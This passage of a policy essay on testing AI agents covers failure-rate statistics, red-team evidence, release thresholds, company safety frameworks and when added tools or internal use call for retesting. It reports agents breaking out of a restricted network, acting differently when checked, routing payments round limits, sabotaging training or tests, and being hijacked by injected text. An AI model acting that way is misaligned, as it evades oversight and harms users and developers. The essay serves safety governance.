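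These figures assume independent runs on tasks that resemble real use. Running 30 tasks 100 times each gives 3,000 runs but still covers only 30 tasks. If the agent reliably fails on some kinds of task and never on others, passing all 30 would not rule out failures on as many as 9.5% of tasks in real use. Adding new tasks is usually better than repeating old ones, although only repeats can find a failure that happens occasionally on the same task.

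The rarer a failure is, the larger a test must be to give useful evidence about it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a result with no failures should shift someone's belief between two possible failure rates, one half the other. If 520 benchmark prompts produce no failures, someone who initially considered rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability should fall only to about 44%, so the same benchmark gives almost no evidence about failures this rare.

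A better attack can provide more evidence than thousands of extra prompts. Kaur imagines a testing campaign that draws harmful behaviour out of an unsafe model 90% of the time and out of a safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If fixed prompts drew out harmful behaviour at rates of only 0.1% and 0.05% respectively, the same shift would take roughly 4,400 clean results. But a campaign that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence of whether a model is safe, even if its success rate is high. These figures are illustrative, and testers would have to try an attack on models already known to be safe or unsafe to estimate the real ones.

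Larger test sets also find more kinds of failure. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) increased the number of automatically written test cases from 10 to 100 in two agent environments and found a wider range of unsafe tool use. The gains shrank as cases were added, and coverage remained incomplete.

Forecasting may help with the rarest failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each query was to produce a bad response. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably as they sampled more queries, which let them forecast failures at up to a thousand times the number of queries they had tested. A developer with 3,000 varied queries might learn something about the failures to expect across 3 million. The forecasts would still depend on the test queries resembling real ones, which is harder to arrange for an agent that reads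 live pages and attackers' messages.

When a test compares two systems rather than bounding a rare failure, the number of runs it needs depends on the size of the difference to be detected. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that detecting a two-percentage-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent at typical levels of variation, and a one-point improvement takes 36. It also recommends reporting how often at least one of several attempts succeeds and how often all of them do. In a safety test, the first figure is useful when an attacker needs only one success, and the second when a safeguard has to work every time.

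### What result permits release

The acceptable failure rate should depend on how much harm a failure would cause. If the browser agent handles a million tasks a day and its developer will accept at most ten small mistaken payments a day, the limit is 1 in 100,000. A rate of 1 in 100 might be fine for the research assistant fetching an irrelevant page. Setting these limits before the test prevents a developer from deciding afterwards that whatever rate it measured is acceptable.

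Clymer and colleagues describe a stricter version for misuse. The developer sets a limit on expected harm, such as deaths per year or financial damage, and does not release the system if its estimated risk exceeds that limit. A red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, measures how much effort this takes. Its members should be more skilled than the expected attackers and have at least the same affordances. The safeguards in the test should be no stronger than those in the product.

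The estimate also has to cover the period after release, when attackers may find a new way past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer needs a month to respond, a figure they admit is arbitrary, and require the risk to stay below the limit throughout that month, even if the safeguards suddenly stop working. The rule is definite, but many of its inputs come from surveys of experts, so an estimate just under the limit should offer little reassurance.

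Developers usually use capability results to choose safeguards rather than to pass or fail a model. Weak safeguards may be enough if the model can't help with an attack even with the best tools, but if it can, release depends on how well the safeguards work. Shevlane and colleagues propose that a developer with worrying results could cancel the release or change the deployment plan, for instance by adjusting any of the nine variables they list. They warn that even a small, restricted release could pose extreme risk if the model is sufficiently capable and poorly aligned.

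### The model at its maximum or the product in context

People disagree about how much any test of the model itself can establish. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question without specifying a context. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email's text may be only a reminder about a deadline, and the harm is in the linked page, which the model never sees. A model could therefore be sure of refusing all phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

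The same problem arises wherever an attacker can split a harmful project into innocent parts. Someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask general questions about biology. Someone spreading disinformation could ask for accurate summaries of real news and add the misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse, such as email scanners, to sit outside the model. They think any model can be misused, so they want red teams to look for early warnings of what attackers can now do.

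Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. They also make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and they think testing models still has some use.

Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful. A year earlier, Shevlane and colleagues had argued that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could pose risks even in a product that seems harmless, so they wanted assessments of both the model and its area of use. They also advised testing models with and without added tools.

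The phishing argument is convincing about refusals, because no refusal test can show that a model will detect a harmful purpose the user has hidden from it. The argument is much less convincing about capabilities. Given suitable tools, a model's ability to find an unknown flaw in a bank's software depends little on which product it runs in. That ability also matters if someone steals the weights, since the thief won't use the developer's product. The 2024 case also rested partly on dangerous biological information being readily available online. Anthropic's August 2026 judgement that one of its models could provide help unavailable elsewhere weakens that part of the case.

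Testing a model's maximum capabilities can show that it is able to send money, but not whether a particular product will send it to the wrong person or whether a tired user will approve the payment. A developer with one model and ten products therefore needs one thorough set of capability tests and ten sets of product tests. It needs the capability tests to learn what can happen when a safeguard fails, and the product tests to estimate how often that will be.

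### Restricting the system instead

When a test would need 300,000 clean runs, removing the affordance may be easier than running the test. Stix and colleagues propose managing the risk of losing control of AI by changing the deployment context, the affordances and the permissions, which people can do without settling which capabilities are dangerous. They would have a developer ask whether the task needs each affordance, and then grant only the permissions that the task requires.

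How strict the tests should be depends on the deployment. Stix and colleagues call a deployment high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and could spread before anyone has time to respond. They put critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development in this category. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

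For the browser agent, a developer might limit payments to existing payees and £50 a day. The agent could still pay the wrong payee, but it could lose at most £50 per user per day. The developer may then be able to tolerate a higher failure rate, and so need fewer test runs. Removing one of the three properties in Meta's rule for agents can similarly simplify the injection tests.

Restricting a system's access makes it less useful. Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to give AI systems ever wider access, and they think more advanced systems may persuade people to loosen the restrictions or find ways around them. OpenAI's agents have already broken out of a restricted network.

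A restriction therefore needs its own test. For the payment limit, testers would try a payment of £51, ten payments of £49, a subscription that renews every hour, and a purchase in another currency. They would also check whether the agent can raise the limit through the bank's settings page, add a new payee, or use a card number it finds in an old email. If the bank enforces the limit, a few dozen well-chosen attempts may be enough, because the same request should get the same result each time. A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions would take thousands of runs to test.

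If a deployment restricts what an agent can do, testers also need to rerun the tests for unrequested actions with the restriction in place, because it can create choices the unrestricted agent would never face. For example, an agent that can't pay a new supplier might tell the user, or it might persuade an existing payee to pass the money on.

Human approval is another common restriction, and developers often plan to remove it once the agent has a good record. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that this record measures how often the agent fails when a person checks its actions, but the developer needs to know how often it will fail without those checks. A reviewer may have corrected small errors without recording them, or the agent may behave differently when it expects a check. Before removing the approval step, a developer can run the agent without it in a simulated shop and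 bank, where a mistaken payment loses no real money.

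## When added tools require new tests, and who must run them

Suppose a developer finishes testing its browser agent in March and connects it to customers' bank accounts in April. The model's weights have not changed, but the agent can now lose people's money, and nobody has measured how often it does. A rule that requires new tests only after new training would not cover this change, nor would it cover a rewritten system prompt, a lifted spending cap, or a release to ten times as many users.

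Company policies have mostly tied new tests to changes in the model. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company adopted a rule in October 2024 that required a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training. Better tools might count among those later improvements, but they could be in use for months before anyone had to test them.

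### Auditing every change of access

Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing every proposed change in a system's affordances, including new tools, new scaffolding, weaker guardrails and wider distribution. Each audit would consist of a risk assessment, scenario planning and evaluations. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), a companion essay, also counts deployment inside the developer's company as a change that needs a risk assessment.

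Sharkey and colleagues say developers should repeat the audit when they change a database from which the system retrieves information. If the database grows while the system is running, auditors need to check it constantly rather than just once, as they could with a fixed collection of documents. The same reasoning applies to a mailbox or the open web, where strangers add new text every day. Tests before launch can't cover pages that nobody has written yet, so the developer also has to monitor the agent afterwards.

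They also want access to widen in stages, with an audit before each stage. Their stages concern who can use the system, but the idea works for permissions too. The developer of the browser agent might start with its own staff and read-only access, then let a thousand customers use the agent to write drafts. Later it could let the agent send messages that a person has approved, and finally send messages without approval.

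Each stage produces evidence for the next. If a thousand customers give the agent 20 tasks a day, it will complete about 600,000 tasks in a month. If none of those tasks causes harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 200,000. Few developers could run enough tests to establish that bound. But the estimate covers only failures that somebody would notice, and only the permissions the agent had that month, so a month of harmless drafts is weak evidence that the agent will be safe once it can send messages.

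A developer that still controls a system can disconnect a tool that causes trouble. Sharkey and colleagues want developers to have clear ways to recall a system or restrict its affordances. They also oppose letting systems acquire new software tools without limits, since an agent that installs its own tools can move itself to a later stage without an audit.

### What current rules count as a change

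The table compares five sets of rules that are relevant when a developer adds a tool, using the versions described here. Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dates from September 2025. The European Commission published the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice in July 2025. SB 53, California's law on the largest AI models, took effect in January 2026.

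| Rules | What triggers a new assessment | Does a new tool count? | Must tests include the tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of a "significantly more capable" model, or an internal model with significantly greater risks; also a general report every three to six months | Not by itself, though it might raise an internal model's risk enough | Not specified |
| OpenAI | A new frontier model, a large advance in agents, or a significant change in how an existing model is deployed | Yes, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply | Tests should use the best available scaffolding |
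| Google DeepMind | A frontier model's first outside release, and later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Only if it has that effect | Tests should add suitable scaffolding and other aids |
| EU Code | Anything that materially undermines the developer's case that the risks are acceptable | Yes, if the change is material; access to more tools is a listed example | Tool access should match the expected use |
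| SB 53 | Release of a new frontier model or a substantially modified one | The developer sets the criteria | Not specified |

The EU Code is the clearest here. It requires a new assessment for material changes in how other companies build the model into their systems, as well as for new tools. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the assessment before customers get the changed model. The weak point is the word "material". Connecting a bank account surely qualifies and adding a second weather service surely doesn't, but the developer makes the first judgement about everything in between.

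OpenAI's framework also covers changes in deployment, such as significant new features. Giving a chat model its first browser would probably qualify, while adding a fiftieth connector to an office program probably would not. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analysed how binding the framework is and concluded that it requests some evaluations but requires none. OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without the company's safety advisory group and can reject its recommendations, subject to oversight by a committee of the board.

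Part of Coggins and colleagues' case is that the framework is only a PDF file, but almost any voluntary policy would fail by that standard. Their point about leadership is more specific to OpenAI. Even a well-written rule that new tools must be tested would not guarantee a test if the person who wants to launch the tool can also waive the test.

Anthropic's policy ties extra analyses to models, but one of its risk thresholds depends partly on what a system can access. The threshold covers AI systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets" and have a moderate ability to act autonomously and covertly. A system could therefore cross it by gaining access, without new training. If a public product did so, the policy would not require a separate analysis, and Anthropic would address the change in its next general report.

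That wait could be about seven months. A general report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months after publication. If Anthropic connected a tool the day after that date, the next general report would be the first to cover it, though Anthropic might discuss the tool earlier in a system card. The policy also addresses only catastrophic risks, so it wouldn't require tests for an agent that sometimes pays the wrong person.

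SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they decide when a model is modified enough to need a new public report. A developer could include new tools in its criteria, but the law does not require this. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. If so, a clear rule about tools in one company's policy, or the lack of one, could later carry over into the law.

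### Who decides that a trigger has been met

Most of these triggers contain a word such as "significant" or "material", so whether they are met depends on who applies them. People can disagree even about a numerical threshold, such as the one in Anthropic's policy for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic declared this threshold met, based on what it expects from future models. A system card dated the day before had concluded, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's newest released model did not meet it.

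In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. So a company and an outside reviewer with extensive access to its data could disagree about when a threshold was crossed, even though Anthropic had revised its definition that same month. Nobody has yet defined a material change in tools as carefully as Anthropic defined this threshold.

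The date matters because crossing this threshold is one of two conditions that oblige Anthropic to get an outside review of its risk report. The other is that the public version omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually make the final decision, though a trust that helps govern the company can request an outside review.

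One reason not to leave such decisions to insiders, according to Apollo Research, is that a company's own auditors may be lenient because they don't want colleagues to think they are slowing the work down. Apollo Research sells outside audits, so it has an interest in this argument, but the pressure it describes is real when a product team has already announced a launch date. The essay also warns that outside audits can create false confidence. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies.

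Outside reviewers can't check every connector in advance. Anthropic's policy gives them 30 days to comment on a report, and a product team may add several tools in that time. It would be more practical for the developer to test each important change and for an outsider to check later that it did. Anthropic already commissions a similar review about once a year to check whether it followed its procedures. Reviewers can't establish this way that the tests were good, but they could easily compare the date of each test with the date the tool went live.

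### When somebody else connects the tools

Companies that build products on a model, called integrators, add many of its tools, and users add more by connecting their own accounts. The model's developer, the integrator and the user can each test things that the others can't.

| | Can test | Usually can't test |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's full ability with safeguards off; refusals and hijacking with simulated versions of common tools | The integrator's real data, permissions, instructions and approval steps |
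| Integrator | The finished product, with its own tools and realistic copies of its data | The model without safeguards, or its internal activity |
| User | Whether a few ordinary tasks work | Rare failures and skilled attacks |

The developer's main disadvantage is that it knows too little about how others use the model. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledged that it knew less about how outsiders used Claude Opus 4.6 than about its own use. The integrator knows its product well but may have no one who can write an adaptive attack. Users can't reasonably be expected to run thousands of trials before connecting a calendar, so whoever offers the connection should already have tested what happens once it is made.

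Dangerous cases can go untested when the developer and the integrator each rely on the other's work. For example, a clinic's software supplier might connect a model to the appointment system. The developer has tested the model for hijacking with a simulated calendar, and the supplier has checked that ordinary bookings work. Neither has tested a patient's message that contains hidden instructions to cancel everyone else's appointments. The developer may assume that the supplier limited the model to one patient's records, while the supplier may assume that the low attack success rates the developer measured also apply to the supplier's product.

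The rules on AI models don't close this gap. SB 53 applies to companies that train very large models, which the supplier has not done. The European Commission's guidance on the AI Act generally treats a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and connecting a tool uses no training compute. Under the EU Code, the developer takes account of integrations that it plans or knows about, but it may never have heard of the clinic. The AI Act has separate duties for systems in certain high-risk uses, but outside those uses, the developer and the supplier could both comply with these rules without testing the hidden message. Privacy or liability law may still make one of them pay for the damage.

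Contracts could help get added tools tested. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the company's policy. A developer could go further and make access to riskier features conditional on tests. It would give the integrator a set of attacks and harmless control tasks to run on its own product. Until the integrator returned the results, the developer could limit the number of requests or block some kinds of tool call. Testing would be a burden for a two-person company, so the requirement makes more sense for agents that can move money or change medical records than for one that summarises public web pages.

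Sharkey and colleagues propose using a deployment audit to decide whether customers may train the model further, rewrite its system prompt or replace its retrieval database. The audit would take place before the developer offers these options to anyone.

### Agents inside the developer's own company

A developer's own staff often use a model before customers do, with wider access than any customer would have. Anthropic deployed Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, and by February 2026 was using it in research, model training, security and product safeguards, sometimes without a human operator. An agent in these roles could damage the training of the next model or the tests meant to check it, whereas a customer's agent might delete the customer's files.

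Internal use can also go on for months without a public release. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's recent productivity gains came from unreleased models. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026. If a developer tests models thoroughly only before release, such models may do a great deal of work before they are tested, and some may never be thoroughly tested because they are never released. The research model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face was also not a product.

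Internal use is safer in some ways because the developer knows its staff and can record everything an agent does. Anthropic's October 2024 policy reflected this by requiring intensive red-teaming for general release but accepting access controls and monitoring for internal use. That is reasonable if the main worry is misuse by customers, but less so if the agent itself might cause harm, because it has more to damage inside the company. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that several kinds of misaligned behaviour are more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through outside use.

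The rules cover internal use unevenly. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, so staff may start using the model before the analysis appears. The August report also covers a review process before internal deployment. OpenAI's framework includes agents that only its staff use, if they represent a substantial advance. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries to the state, every three months by default.

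thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, passes on a criticism from Nathan Calvin, who objects that a second Anthropic document has no binding provisions on internal deployment. This is the company's "frontier compliance framework", which is separate from its main policy. If Calvin is right, Anthropic's firmer commitments on internal use are in the document it can most easily rewrite.

A developer could also use staged access internally. A new agent would begin in a sandbox with no passwords, then read company code, then propose changes for a person to review, and only later make changes alone. Anthropic's February report supports treating the last step as the most serious. According to the report, serious sabotage is very unlikely if models can't reliably carry out complex technical work and people closely review what they do, but sabotage is highly plausible if models routinely do the work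 of senior technical staff with very little oversight. So removing the reviewer would call for new tests even if the agent gets no new tools.

### A workable threshold for retesting

Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals put safety ahead of cost. Auditing every change would be expensive for a company with a busy product team. If the team added four connectors a week and each full assessment took six weeks, 24 assessments would be under way at any time, most of them for tools that barely affect the risk.

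Frequent testing can also make the tests worse. Anthropic once had to complete its main evaluations every three months. In 2024, it finished one round three days late and reported that the delay had improved the results, because its staff had more time to draw out the model's abilities. Some tests in that round still lacked basic techniques for doing so. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Hurried tests tend to understate a model's abilities, so testing more often may offer less protection if the tests are done poorly.

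But a threshold that catches only large changes can miss small ones that add up. Suppose the browser agent gets read access to the calendar in January, read access to email in February and the ability to fetch web pages in March. Each change looks small, but by the end of March the agent has private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out, which are the three conditions for data theft. The developer should therefore compare each new configuration with the last one it fully tested, rather than with the most recent one.

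Replacing "material" with a list of specific changes would also help. The list below draws on the EU Code, Sharkey and colleagues' categories of affordance, and the ways tools have caused harm so far. The right-hand column gives only the first tests to repeat, since the full set depends on the product.

| Change since the last full test | Example | First tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can change something new outside the system | It can pay bills or publish posts | Unrequested actions |
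| Strangers can put text in front of the model | It reads incoming email | Injection |
| The agent gains private data, or logins that lead to further accounts | It connects to a mailbox that can reset passwords | Injection, and attempts to extend its own access |
| The developer weakens a safeguard or drops an approval step | Payments under £50 no longer need a person | Safeguards and unrequested actions |
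| Use grows greatly, or runs become much longer | The agent works overnight without supervision | More and longer runs of the existing tests |
| The instructions, scaffolding or retrieval database change substantially | A new prompt encourages the model to use its tools | Refusals and capabilities |

A connector that does none of these things would get a short automatic check, in which the developer confirms what the tool can actually do and runs a small fixed set of tasks with it. The EU Code similarly provides for lighter evaluations between full assessments, and a change in affordances is one of the times it suggests for running them. If one connector in twenty crosses the threshold, the team that adds four a week would have about one full assessment under way at a time instead of 24.

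The threshold also has to cover tools that change after their test. The company that runs a calendar connector might add a "delete all" function without telling the agent's developer. The developer can keep the agent from using it by locking the connector to the tested version, or by having its own software block any function that was absent from the test. Either method takes much less work than repeating the tests every week in case something has changed.

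Developers should also reconsider existing tools when they move to a better model. A browser that posed little risk with last year's model may pose much more with this year's. The UK's AI Security Institute admitted after its August incident that it had revisited its judgement on internet access too late. Approval for a tool should therefore name the model it applies to and expire when the developer replaces that model.
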